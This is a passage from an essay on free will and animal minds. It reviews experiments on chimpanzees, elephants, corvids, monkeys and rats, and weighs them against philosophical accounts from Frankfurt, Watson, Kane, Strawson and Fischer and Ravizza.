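To pass, a child or an ape has to see that there are two possible outcomes and work out what to do about them. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) found that three-year-olds struggle mainly with the second part. Seed and Dickerson, in *Future thinking*, describe an older experiment in which children laid out mats to catch a toy mouse that could go down either branch of a slide. Few of the three- to five-year-olds put out two mats, but the children could say where the mouse would have landed if it had gone the other way. Apes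 may also misunderstand tubes, since chimpanzees tend to expect food dropped into a slanted tube to fall straight down.

Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, investigated whether the task was a fair test for chimpanzees. When the experimenter dropped a reward down each of two parallel tubes at once, the chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24 per cent of trials, even though there was no uncertainty about where the rewards would come out. This suggests that the movement itself is awkward for them. But when a single reward could come down either tube, they covered both exits on just 3 per cent of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf reasonably conclude that the difficulty was at least partly mental.

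### Chimpanzees that prepare for both

In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) tried a more natural task. Fifteen chimpanzees practiced steadying two tilting platforms with their hands or feet. Each platform held a piece of food, and a human competitor tried to steal one piece by dropping a stone through a tube to tip its platform. The tube was sometimes straight, so that the stone could hit only one platform, and sometimes forked, so that it could hit either.

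The chimpanzees steadied both platforms on 73 per cent of trials with the forked tube and 49 per cent with the straight one. They did not improve with practice, so they probably hadn't learned the response during the test. Engelmann's team concluded that chimpanzees may represent alternative outcomes and prepare for both.

Redshaw and Suddendorf objected that the chimpanzees steadied both platforms on about half the trials with the straight tube, even though one of them was safe. They also pointed out that the chimpanzees might have been thinking "I want this food and that food" instead of "the stone will hit this platform or that one". A tube exit above each piece of food could have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to both.

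In their 2024 reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues accept that the number of exits may have affected the chimpanzees' attention. But they note that the other explanation doesn't fit an experiment Engelmann and colleagues published in 2021, in which they hid a piece of apple in one of two containers. Chimpanzees that found it in the first container stopped searching, so they didn't seem to expect food in both. The researchers also acknowledge that when one place had to contain a reward and another only might, chimpanzees didn't choose as they should have if they were reasoning about possibilities.

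Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (2026), returned to a single falling reward, which avoids the problem of wanting two pieces of food. They mounted a tube shaped like an upside-down U where a chimpanzee could comfortably reach both ends. They trained 21 chimpanzees to catch food from a straight tube, but never taught them to use both hands.

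Eleven of the chimpanzees covered both ends at least once in their first session of 18 trials. Four did so on at least half of those trials, and one on all 18. The chimpanzees then took the test in pairs. Partners covered one end each on only 12 of 684 trials, although the researchers had expected them to do this. More individuals began to cover both ends, perhaps because they were competing for the food. Eight did so on at least half the trials when later tested alone. Gradual learning is an unlikely explanation, because several had used both hands from early on and performance didn't depend on the number of trials.

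The chimpanzees were less consistent than four-year-olds, and seven of them never covered both ends. But one chimpanzee that understands the problem would show that the ability isn't unique to humans.

Elephants did much worse. Of the 12 that Hope and colleagues tested, only one, Nammei, often covered both exits, by putting the tip of her trunk under one and curling the rest under the other. She first did this after 205 trials. From then on she did it on 46 per cent of the trials she did alone, and got the food on 61.5 per cent. She would have got it on about 73 per cent if her curled trunk had never missed and she had caught half the pieces on the other trials. She started so late that she may simply have learned that the movement brought more food.

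### What covering both exits shows

A chimpanzee might cover both ends of the tube because food comes out of both, without thinking about where this piece will go. Warren's team acknowledge this possibility. An experimenter could test it by blocking one arm of the tube in full view. A chimpanzee that just reaches for tube ends should still cover both, while one that considers where the food could fall should cover only the open end. Engelmann's chimpanzees did something like covering the blocked end when they steadied a platform that wasn't in danger.

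Children could also pass without much understanding. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that a child might match a hand to each exit, or think "maybe left, maybe right" without grasping that the reward can't come out of both. They suggest that other animals may represent alternative possibilities without representing that these exclude each other, and they think the alternating cells in the rat hippocampus support this. If they are right, other animals also have alternatives in mind, but humans understand more clearly how those alternatives are related.

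The forked-tube task may also have little to do with free will. The child or chimpanzee has to prepare for something outside its control, whereas someone choosing between two jobs considers what she herself could do. Engelmann and colleagues discuss a proposal that thinking about one's own possible actions comes first. They cite a task in which three-year-olds chose sensibly between a container that was certain to give them what they wanted and one that only might. A creature could therefore fail the forked-tube task and still be able to weigh its own options.

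### Planning for later

Choosing a career requires people to consider needs they don't have yet. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans would save a tool for later. The apes first learned to use the tool to get food from a device. The researchers then blocked access to the device, let them choose from suitable and unsuitable tools, and moved the apes to another room. When the apes returned an hour later, they often brought back a suitable tool. Two of them also did this after a night away.

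In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results with five ravens, which don't normally use tools. The ravens learned to open a box of food with a particular stone. Later, with the box gone, they usually picked the stone from a tray of objects, although the box wouldn't return for 15 minutes, or in another experiment for 17 hours. They also learned to save a token they could exchange for food, and often chose the tool or token over a smaller treat available immediately.

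Seed and Dickerson note the objection that apes in such experiments might choose a tool because of past experience with it, without imagining its future use. A raven that has repeatedly used a stone to open a box of food will come to value the stone, and may then prefer it to unfamiliar objects in any setting.

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out associative learning. In a further experiment, apes got food just for bringing the tool back, with no device to use it on, and they brought it back much less often. But in 2018 Johan Lind showed that a computer model of associative learning could reproduce the main results of both the ape and the raven studies without representing the future. In the model, food makes the step before it valuable, which makes the step before that valuable, and so on back to picking up the tool.

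In a stronger test, the best choice depends on what will happen later. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows one of two devices, let them choose from five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for the device they had seen and ignored a tool that had worked on the other device. A general liking for useful objects can't explain this, although the crows might have learned to link each device with the tool that worked on it. Hope and colleagues mention other birds of the crow family that also seem to provide for a future need, storing food in places where they had learned they would be hungry the next morning.

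### Raising the bar

Some philosophers think that choosing between options is not enough for free will. Vervoort and Blusiewicz (2020), in *The CMT Model of Free Will*, describe a dog that freezes when its owner shouts at it to stay, looks guilty, and then chases the neighbour's cat anyway. The dog seems to have chosen between two options, but most philosophers reserve real free will for humans. Vervoort and Blusiewicz therefore add that a free agent must use a theory to consciously monitor its action. They define "theory" very broadly, so that someone deciding whether to go to the cinema or visit a friend relies on one when she makes assumptions about how much she would enjoy each.

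They chose this condition partly because they had already assumed that real free will is typically human, so the fact that it favours humans is not independent evidence of a line between humans and other animals. It may also fail to exclude other animals. A rat that skips a long wait for cherry seems to assume that it will do better further round the loop, and nobody knows whether this assumption is conscious. Limiting "theory" to beliefs that a creature can state and defend would exclude the rat, but also many of the quick decisions that people make every day.

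## Wanting different wants and shaping one's own character

A rat on Restaurant Row may weigh cherry against banana, but nobody has seen a rat try to change which flavour it likes. People often try to change what they want. A smoker wishes he didn't crave cigarettes, and a shy woman wishes she enjoyed company more. The best-known compatibilist definition meant to separate persons from other creatures is based on this ability.

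### Desires about desires

The idea of wanting different wants comes from Frankfurt, who also devised the Jones and Black thought experiment. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he calls a desire to do or not do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a particular first-order desire. He accepts that many animals have first-order desires and that some even seem to deliberate, but he thinks only humans appear to have second-order desires.

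Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to feel a desire for the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure that he can't. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act, so this man wants a certain desire to be his will. Frankfurt calls that a second-order volition. The man must already have some desire to concentrate, whereas the doctor may have no desire for the drug.

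Frankfurt calls a creature a wanton if it has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. Wantons may have conflicting desires, put off acting on them and reason carefully about how to get what they want, but they don't care which of their desires they act on. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals that have desires and all very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

He illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and not to take it, and he has sided with the desire not to. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he takes no side. He may plan how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who acts on this craving. The willing addict is delighted with his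 addiction, and if the craving faded he would do what he could to bring it back.

According to Frankfurt, a person has free will if he is free to have the will he wants. All three addicts lack free will, because they would act on the craving whatever they thought of it. But Frankfurt says the willing addict takes the drug "of his own free will", since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to. He may therefore be responsible for taking it, just as Jones was responsible despite having no alternative.

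A woman who keeps breaking her diet doesn't meet this definition because she can't act on the desire she prefers. Animals, if Frankfurt is right, don't meet it because they have no preferences among their desires, so they can't have free will or feel its absence.

The definition is attractive for three reasons. It explains why the man who can't want a red sweet lacks free will, if he wishes he didn't have his aversion. It doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, since earlier causes might give a person the will she wants. And it explains why free will is worth having, because people suffer when desires they reject control what they do.

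Frankfurt thinks a good theory should also explain why we deny free will to animals. He criticises the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who held that in a free action the agent causes something in the brain that no earlier event caused. Frankfurt objects that Chisholm gives no reason to think a man does this when he moves his hand but a rabbit doesn't when it moves its leg. The objection is good if we already know that rabbits lack free will. But Frankfurt assumes this from the start and gives no observations of animals, so his theory's agreement with the assumption is no evidence for it. He does allow that members of another species could turn out to be persons. The philosopher Peter Lipton (2006), answering a reader who asked whether animals have free will, likewise said only that "maybe" no other animal has second-order desires.

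### Monkeys that know when they have forgotten

Experimenters can ask people about their second-order desires, though the wording must distinguish these from first-order desires. About two-thirds of American smokers say in surveys that they want to quit, but that could be a first-order desire not to smoke. To find out whether they have a second-order volition, a survey would have to ask which desire they want to act on, the desire to smoke or the desire not to.

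Researchers can't ask a monkey whether it wants different desires. The closest ability psychologists have tested in animals is metacognition, which resembles the ability to judge one's own judgement that Aquinas denied them. Robert Hampton published the best-known experiment in 2001. A rhesus monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set of four. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey first chose whether to take the test, and on the rest it had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining the test always earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkey liked less.

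Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses on the others. A quarter of its guesses will be right, so if it has to take every test, it will get 60 + 10, or 70 per cent, correct. If it declines at random, its score on the tests it takes will still be about 70 per cent. But if it declines exactly when it has forgotten, its score will rise to 100 per cent.

Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. On some trials he showed no picture, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys declined these tests more often than usual from the first session. When he varied the delay from 12.5 to 200 seconds, one monkey declined more tests after long delays, and the gap between its scores on chosen and forced tests was largest when the tests were hardest.

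Later experiments extended this to other kinds of memory. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to remember the order in which pictures had appeared. They made more mistakes when the two pictures in the test had been close together in the series, and they tended to decline those tests. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, also describes monkeys betting on whether their answers were correct.

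Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for rats in 2007. In the procedure Crystal (2019) describes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, a rat heard a noise lasting two to eight seconds. It then had to press one lever if the noise was among the four shortest in a set of eight, and another if it was among the four longest. Noises of 3.62 and 4.42 seconds were hard to classify, while those of two and eight seconds were easy. Before the levers appeared, the rat could usually choose to take the test by poking its nose into one hole, or decline by using another. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three.

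Three rats declined hard tests more often than easy ones. Their accuracy also fell more steeply on hard noises when they had to take the test than when they chose to. A rat that guessed would earn three pellets on average, so declining made its reward certain but gave it no more food than guessing.

### A simpler explanation

David Smith and colleagues showed in 2008 that an animal could produce these results without knowing anything about its own mind. In their model, the tendency to answer "short" weakens as the noises get longer, and the tendency to answer "long" strengthens. Declining always brings some food, so the animal also has a weak tendency to decline, which is the same for every noise. The animal does whatever it has the strongest tendency to do.

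In an invented example, the noises are numbered from 1 to 8. For noise *n*, the strength of "short" is 0.7^(*n* − 1), the strength of "long" is 0.7^(8 − *n*), and the strength of declining is 0.40.

| Noise | "Short" | "Long" | Decline | Rat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Short |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.40 | Short |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Short |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 | Decline |
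| 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Decline |

Noises 6 to 8 mirror 3 to 1, and the rat answers "long".

The rat's hearing isn't exact, so suppose noise 4 sounds like 3 a quarter of the time, like 4 half the time and like 5 a quarter of the time. If the rat has to take the test, it is wrong only when the noise sounds like 5, so it scores 75 per cent. If it can decline, it takes the test only when the noise sounds like 3, and it is always right. Noise 2 sounds like 1, 2 or 3, so the rat always takes that test and gets it right. The rat therefore declines hard tests, and does better on those it chooses to take than on those it is forced to take, although nothing in the model represents how sure it is.

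Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, applied the same reasoning to Hampton's monkeys, with a fading memory in place of the noise. When the memory is weak, or when there was no picture to remember, the tendency to decline is the strongest. Crystal, who had thought his own rats showed metacognition, concluded that neither experiment establishes it. He added that Mike Le Pelley's model of ordinary associative learning can also reproduce both sets of results.

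In *Play It Again*, Foote (2010) tried to avoid the problem by letting rats hear a noise again before the test. If rats ask for a repeat when they are unsure, they should do worse after repeats they choose than after repeats the experimenter imposes, because the imposed ones include trials on which they were already confident. Her rats showed this pattern on difficult noises, and she took it as evidence of metacognition. She and Crystal later decided that the results overall were too mixed to support that conclusion.

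The case for monkeys is stronger, partly because some have applied the decline response immediately to new kinds of test. But Hampton (2009), in *Converging evidence or multiple mechanisms?*, points out that success on such tests does not show which mechanism produced it.

### From knowing to wanting

Even if monkeys know when they have forgotten, that doesn't make them persons in Frankfurt's sense. The monkey wants a peanut, judges that it probably doesn't remember the picture well enough to win one, and settles for a pellet. A wanton could also monitor its memory to get what it wants, because knowing that one has forgotten a picture doesn't involve any attitude toward one's desire for peanuts.

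An animal could monitor its desires and still lack what Frankfurt requires, a preference about which desires move it to act. Rats can learn to use their own hunger as a signal, but Crystal and Foote don't count detecting a bodily state as metacognition, and even metacognition would not meet Frankfurt's requirement. The wanton addict may know exactly how strong his craving is, but he has no preference about whether it should move him.

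To show such a preference, an animal would have to try to change the desire itself. A pigeon that disables a tempting key in advance removes an option without changing its appetite. People sometimes do try to change a desire, as when heavy drinkers take the drug naltrexone to reduce their craving for alcohol. The chimpanzees that played with toys while sweets piled up came closer to this than the pigeons, since the distraction may have made them want the sweets less at that moment. But it also got them more sweets, which they already wanted.

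An experimenter could take a monkey that eats sweets whenever it can, even though it would get a large helping of nuts for leaving the sweets alone, and teach it what two drinks do. One dulls its appetite for sweets for an hour. The other doesn't affect the monkey, but the experimenter locks the sweets away whenever the monkey chooses it. The monkey gets the nuts with either drink, so if it only wants the nuts, it has no reason to prefer the one that changes its appetite.

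It might still prefer that drink because craving sweets it can't reach is unpleasant. The philosopher Gary Watson argues similarly in *Free Agency* (1975) that people can have a reason to get rid of a desire, by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower, just because it is a nuisance, whatever they think of its object. The best evidence would therefore be an animal that worked to lose a desire it could satisfy easily and pleasantly, with no gain in food or comfort. It would be like a man who enjoys malicious gossip, suffers nothing for it, and still wishes he didn't enjoy it. The animal would also have to do this in a new situation, so that past rewards couldn't explain its behavior. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment.

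A failure would mean little, since most people wouldn't give up most of their pleasures in these conditions either. Experimenters learn that the gossip disapproves of his own enjoyment mainly because he tells them. Yudanin (2019) argues in *Animal Choice and Human Freedom* that language makes human freedom possible and distinguishes it from the choices animals make. If forming a desire about a desire requires words, no animal without language could pass, however good the test was. But the claim that it requires words would need its own argument, and if monkeys monitor their memories, at least one kind of self-knowledge doesn't require words.

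### Choosing what kind of chooser to be

Some philosophers and scientists think free will requires more than a preference among existing desires. In *Responsibility for Self*, Charles Taylor argues that people also judge their desires as noble or base, or as courageous or cowardly. His dog "evaluates" a beefsteak too, in that it wants it. A man who puts off lunch to swim first is only arranging to satisfy both desires. But a man who wants to run away and refuses because running would be cowardly is rejecting the desire itself, because of the kind of person he wants to be. Taylor thinks this ability to judge desires makes people responsible for what they are in a way that even the higher animals are not.

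In *The Neural Basis of Free Will* (2013), the neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse draws a related distinction between choosing an action and choosing to become a different kind of chooser. A tiger can choose which deer to chase, but it can't decide to become a tiger that leaves deer alone. A person can decide to become a vegetarian and, after a few years, may no longer want meat. Tse argues that only humans have this second ability.

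He also proposes a mechanism by which present choices could shape future ones without anything causing itself. A nerve cell fires when its inputs meet certain criteria, and the brain can change those criteria before the next inputs arrive. A decision can therefore change how the brain will respond later, though not the brain activity that is producing the decision. The mechanism alone doesn't distinguish humans, because learning changes the connections between nerve cells in other animals too. Rats that have pressed a lever for food thousands of times, for example, keep pressing it even when they no longer want the food. The difference would have to be that people sometimes try to change how they will choose.

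Whether an animal deliberately shapes itself can be tested, at least for skills. In 2018 Melissa Brinums and colleagues told children that they would later be tested on one of several games, then let them play with all of them. Six- and seven-year-olds worked on their future abilities by spending more time on the game that would be tested, but four-year-olds generally didn't. Many young animals get better at fighting or hunting through play, but there is no good evidence that they play in order to improve. An experimenter could show an ape which of two devices it would face the next day, then let it practise on either one with no food inside. If it chose the right device the first time, without ever having been rewarded for practising, that would be some evidence that apes can prepare their own skills for the future, as well as their tools.

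However, an ape that passed would have chosen to improve a skill, not to change what it cared about. People who train themselves to be more patient or less envious come closer to what Tse has in mind, but this usually takes years, which makes it very hard to study in any species.

The American philosopher Robert Kane, a libertarian, developed a related idea in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that she is trying to do both at once, and that the conflict stirs up indeterminism in her brain, so that nothing settles in advance which effort will succeed. Either way, she does something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions, because each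 one makes her slightly more or less the kind of person who stops to help. Her later actions can then follow from her character and still be free, because she helped to form it.

Self-forming actions resemble Balaguer's torn decisions, raise the same worry about luck, and are no easier to test. A dog torn between its owner's call and a rabbit also has conflicting motives, and whichever wins may become a habit. Kane would say that the dog's conflict isn't between what it wants and what it thinks it ought to do. That is plausible, but it makes the difference depend on whether the dog understands "ought", and a purely indeterministic account doesn't explain that understanding.

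### Why should a higher desire speak for the agent?

Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stay off the drug because he has a second-order volition in its favour. In *Free Agency*, Watson asks why that volition should count as the addict's own view, since it is just another desire. It adds to the desires that oppose the craving, but doesn't show which desire the addict identifies with. He might be a wanton about his second-order desires and not care which of them wins. A desire of any higher order would raise the same question.

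Frankfurt anticipated this objection and replied that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, and that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary. He argues that if decisive commitment, rather than a desire about that desire, makes it the person's own, then the person could commit himself directly to a course of action without forming any desire about his desires.

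Watson thinks people usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. He therefore distinguishes what a person values from what she merely desires. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, but she places no value on its drowning. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good in doing so. For Watson, people act unfreely when a desire like this moves them against their own judgement of what is worth doing.

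His objection seems right to me only if it applies to animals as well as people.

A monkey that took the appetite-dulling drink might simply have one more desire than other monkeys, a desire about its own appetite. In that case, passing Frankfurt's test would not show that the monkey had a point of view on its own conduct. Watson thinks that animals have only appetites and perhaps passions, and no system of values, though he adds that this is just what people normally suppose. He concedes that valuing is hard to define by behaviour, because anyone who values a thing will also tend to pursue it. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and aims she would put into words and defend when calm, which again leaves out any creature that can't speak.

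A desire might also be an animal's own even if the animal doesn't endorse it. Wilcox (2022), in *The Harm of Desire Modification in Non-Human Animals*, accepts that animals, apart from possible borderline cases, can't reflect on or endorse their desires. But he thinks it would harm a dog to operate on its brain so that it wanted only one walk a week, even if the dog were just as content afterwards. In his view, the operation would bypass the dog's own part in forming its desires and make the new desire less its own. If he is right, dogs have a modest version of what Frankfurt was trying to describe.

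### The regress of self-creation

People who remake themselves have to start from somewhere. Galen Strawson used this fact to argue that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. A version of his argument runs as follows:

1. People act as they do because of how they are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must therefore be ultimately responsible for how she is, at least in the mental respects that produced it.
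3. To be responsible for that, she must have chosen to be that way.
4. She must have made that choice on the basis of preferences and values she already had.
5. To be responsible for those, she must have chosen them too, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Nobody has made an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible. The man who became a vegetarian did so because he cared about animals, and perhaps he had earlier decided to become more compassionate. But something made compassion appeal to him, and if he traces his reasons back far enough, he will reach a temperament and an upbringing he didn't choose.

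Kane tries to stop the regress at self-forming actions. He argues that the businesswoman's past doesn't determine what she does in the alley, so part of her character begins with that choice. Strawson replies that if her past doesn't determine the choice, chance does, and chance can't make her responsible for how she turns out. Because the regress doesn't depend on determinism, indeterminism can't easily stop it.

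If free will requires a person to have created her character entirely, no human or other animal has it, so the definition doesn't meet the requirement that ordinary humans pass. If it requires only that she can use some parts of her character to reshape others, most adults pass, though they differ a great deal in how much they manage to change. This second version of Tse's proposal is the one worth testing, but the ability it describes gives people more influence over themselves without making them the ultimate source of what they do.

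Frankfurt doesn't require self-creation, since he allows that someone else could be responsible for a person's having the will she wants. In his example, two people who are unaware of each other flick separate switches at the same moment. Either switch would have turned on the light, and each person is fully responsible for its coming on. Likewise, if someone had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, that person and the addict could both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. This avoids the regress, but it is hard to accept in every case. In his introduction to a 1982 collection of essays, Watson asks about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth to be content with their lives. They may have the wills they want, but few people would call them free.

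### People who seldom reflect

Most people eat breakfast without forming any view about their desire for toast. If every free action required a second-order volition, very little of what people do would be free. Frankfurt says that adults sometimes act wantonly, some more than others. He also says that a person's will can match her second-order volitions without effort or thought, as when someone who wants to be kind is kind by nature.

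But it is hard to tell a naturally kind woman from a gentle dog by watching them, because both are kind without thinking about it. Any difference would appear when something went wrong. If a new medicine made the woman irritable, she might be dismayed by her own spite and ask her doctor to change the prescription. A dog made irritable by the same medicine would probably snap without being dismayed at its own behavior.

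Some adults, too, might never care which of their desires moves them. Frankfurt would say that such an adult is not a person, a claim that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call "a bit stipulative". He could still hold down a job, keep his promises and understand why others blamed him when he broke them. If people only need to be capable of caring, he may qualify as a person, but an experimenter would then have to detect an ability he never uses. The same would be true of an animal that had the ability but never had occasion to show it.

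## Responding to reasons, including moral ones

An adult who never thinks about his own desires may still change what he does when he has a good reason to. He sells his car if the repairs would cost too much, and he skips a party if he has promised to look after a friend's children. Many compatibilists think this ability to respond to reasons gives people the control that praise and blame require. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential version of the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998).

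### Three grades of responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza assess the mechanism behind an act, or the process that leads to it, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. They don't ask whether the person could have done otherwise, because they accept Frankfurt's argument that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. In Frankfurt's example, Jones's act came from his own deliberation, which would have led to a different act if his reasons had been different and Black hadn't interfered.

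The mechanism has to be receptive to reasons, meaning that the person can recognise them, and reactive, meaning that the person can turn them into choices and actions. The man with the phobia of red sweets may see that a thousand pounds is an excellent reason to eat one and still be unable to do it, so his mechanism is receptive but not reactive.

Fischer and Ravizza define three grades of responsiveness by what a person would do in imagined situations where the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently.

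- Strong: the person would recognise the reason and act on it in every such situation.
- Moderate: the person would recognise such reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one situation.
- Weak: the person would recognise the reason and act on it in at least one situation.

In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) use a $50 concert ticket to explain what an understandable pattern is. To extend their example, suppose Anna, Beth and Carol each buy one. The table shows what each would have done if things had been different.

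| Imagined situation | Anna | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket costs $1,000, which she needs for rent | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, buys anyway | Doesn't see the reason, buys |
| The ticket costs $5 million | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy |
| The ticket costs $6 million | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Doesn't see the reason, tries to buy |
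| Going would break a promise to a sick friend | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, buys anyway | Doesn't see the reason, buys |

Anna is strongly responsive, Beth moderately and Carol only weakly. Fischer and Ravizza think that strong responsiveness is too much to require, because then nobody who knowingly did wrong would be to blame. Yet if Beth broke her promise, she would seem clearly to deserve blame. Weak responsiveness is too little to require, because people like Carol have it even though their pattern of responses makes no sense. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing only if a teenager happened to be reading a certain novel in the café next door.

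A single case of acting on a reason is enough for the moderate grade, because Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to all of them. Critics doubt this, since a drug addict might be able to resist only when somebody threatens to kill him. Fischer and Ravizza reply that such a strong reason would activate a different mechanism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* notes that they give no principled way to tell when the mechanism has changed. This also makes responsiveness hard to test, because an experimenter who raises the stakes may be testing a new mechanism.

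Todd and Tognazzini raise a different objection. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but cannot see yours that way. He slaps you to amuse a friend. He seems to be moderately responsive because his pattern of recognition is nearly perfect, but it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. If Fischer and Ravizza answer that the pattern is too strange to count as moderate responsiveness, they have to excuse Tony when he slaps Jessica too, although he knows that her pain matters. One repair is to require that the person could have recognised the actual reason against the act. We would then need to know whether a dog could recognise the reason not to bite a particular child, since sensitivity to reasons in general would not be enough.

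### How far rats get

Fischer and Ravizza suggest using an imaginary interview about actual and hypothetical cases to find out whether a person's pattern is understandable. An experimenter can't interview a rat, so they have to put it in the situations one at a time.

The usual method, called outcome devaluation, is to make a food unpleasant and see whether the rat stops working for it, as Adams and Dickinson did with sugar pellets. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla ran a more selective test in 1985. Rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The researchers then devalued one food and let the rats choose between the two actions without giving them any food. The rats did less of the action that had earned the devalued food.

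The rats must have combined what they knew about the action with what they had since learned about the food. The action led to nothing during the test, so they could not have learned then that it now led to something nasty. They also carried on with the other action, so they had not become generally reluctant to work. In Thorndike's account of his cats, reward only strengthens a movement, and a rat that worked that way would have kept performing the action as before.

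Rats also change their behavior when an action no longer affects the outcome. In 1980 Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then gave them water just as often when they weren't pressing. They pressed less, even though a press was as likely to be followed by water as before. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on both a belief about what the action will bring and a desire for that outcome. Hammond's procedure tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire.

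Rats do better on this test than some young children. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and colleagues taught young children to touch pictures on a screen to see cartoon clips, and then bored them with one of the clips. Children over two touched the picture for that clip less, but children under two did not.

A rat's responsiveness has an odd limit, however. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a food had made rats ill once, they kept working for it until they tasted it again and seemed to discover that they no longer liked it. A woman who hears on the radio that her favourite cheese has poisoned people can stop buying it without tasting it again.

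Even so, rats easily meet the weak standard if recognising a reason just means being guided by it. Animals also respond to reasons in sensible patterns. A dog that will leave its stick for one sausage will leave it for two, unlike Carol with her tickets. A clever animal may also be moderately responsive to ordinary rewards and dangers, and is excluded mainly by the clause about moral reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza also require people to have made the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. A person does this by seeing that her actions affect the world and accepting that others may fairly resent or blame her for them. A dog can learn that barking gets the door opened, but it probably has no concept of fair blame. So this requirement excludes animals for much the same reason as the moral clause.

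### Treating a fact as a reason

Many philosophers would say that rats don't recognise reasons at all, even when they act in line with them. For example, a fire in a building is a reason to leave. A rat may leave because smoke frightens it, while a man may leave because he sees that the fire makes leaving the right thing to do, so perhaps only the man treats the fire as a reason.

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, say that a creature responds to a fact as a reason if it grasps that the fact favours an action or a belief, and acts or believes because of that. It doesn't need the word "favours", since hardly any adult human thinks in those terms. But its response has to follow what the facts support, and this is hard to show in a creature that can't explain itself.

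In 2024, Giacomo Melis and Susana Monsó proposed a way to test whether a creature treats evidence as a reason. Suppose Amy tells you that it is raining. If you look out and see a dry street, you have new evidence that it isn't, which philosophers call an overriding defeater. If instead you learn that Amy makes things up, you have no new evidence about the weather, but you have lost your reason to believe her. This is called an undermining defeater. Melis and Monsó argue that a creature that responds to an undermining defeater must be keeping track of how well its evidence supports its belief, and so must be treating evidence as a reason.

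Niederl and Virányi cite a study by Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015) in which a person showed dogs which of two containers held food by pointing to it, but later sometimes pointed to the empty one. When that person pointed again, the dogs tended not to follow, though they did follow a new person. The dogs may have judged the first person unreliable. But Niederl and Virányi point out that each empty container had also weakened the link between that person's pointing and food, which would have made the dogs hesitate whether or not they thought about reliability. The same problem arises whenever an animal learns that a source is unreliable by being let down repeatedly.

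People often learn whom to trust in the same way, and very young children don't do it well. In the 2025 study *Nonverbal Rationality?*, two-year-old children, dogs and pigs responded unselectively to unreliability.

### Chimpanzees and undercut evidence

In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published experiments that seem to avoid much of this difficulty, because a single look at something was enough to undercut the evidence. They worked with chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a talk on this research, describes the designs and results.

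In two experiments with 15 chimpanzees, the experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave a clue to its location. The chimpanzee chose a place, saw or heard a clue that pointed to the other one, and chose again. One clue was stronger than the other, and their order varied. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weaker clue came first. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand (χ² = 14.03 in one experiment and 20.52 in the other).

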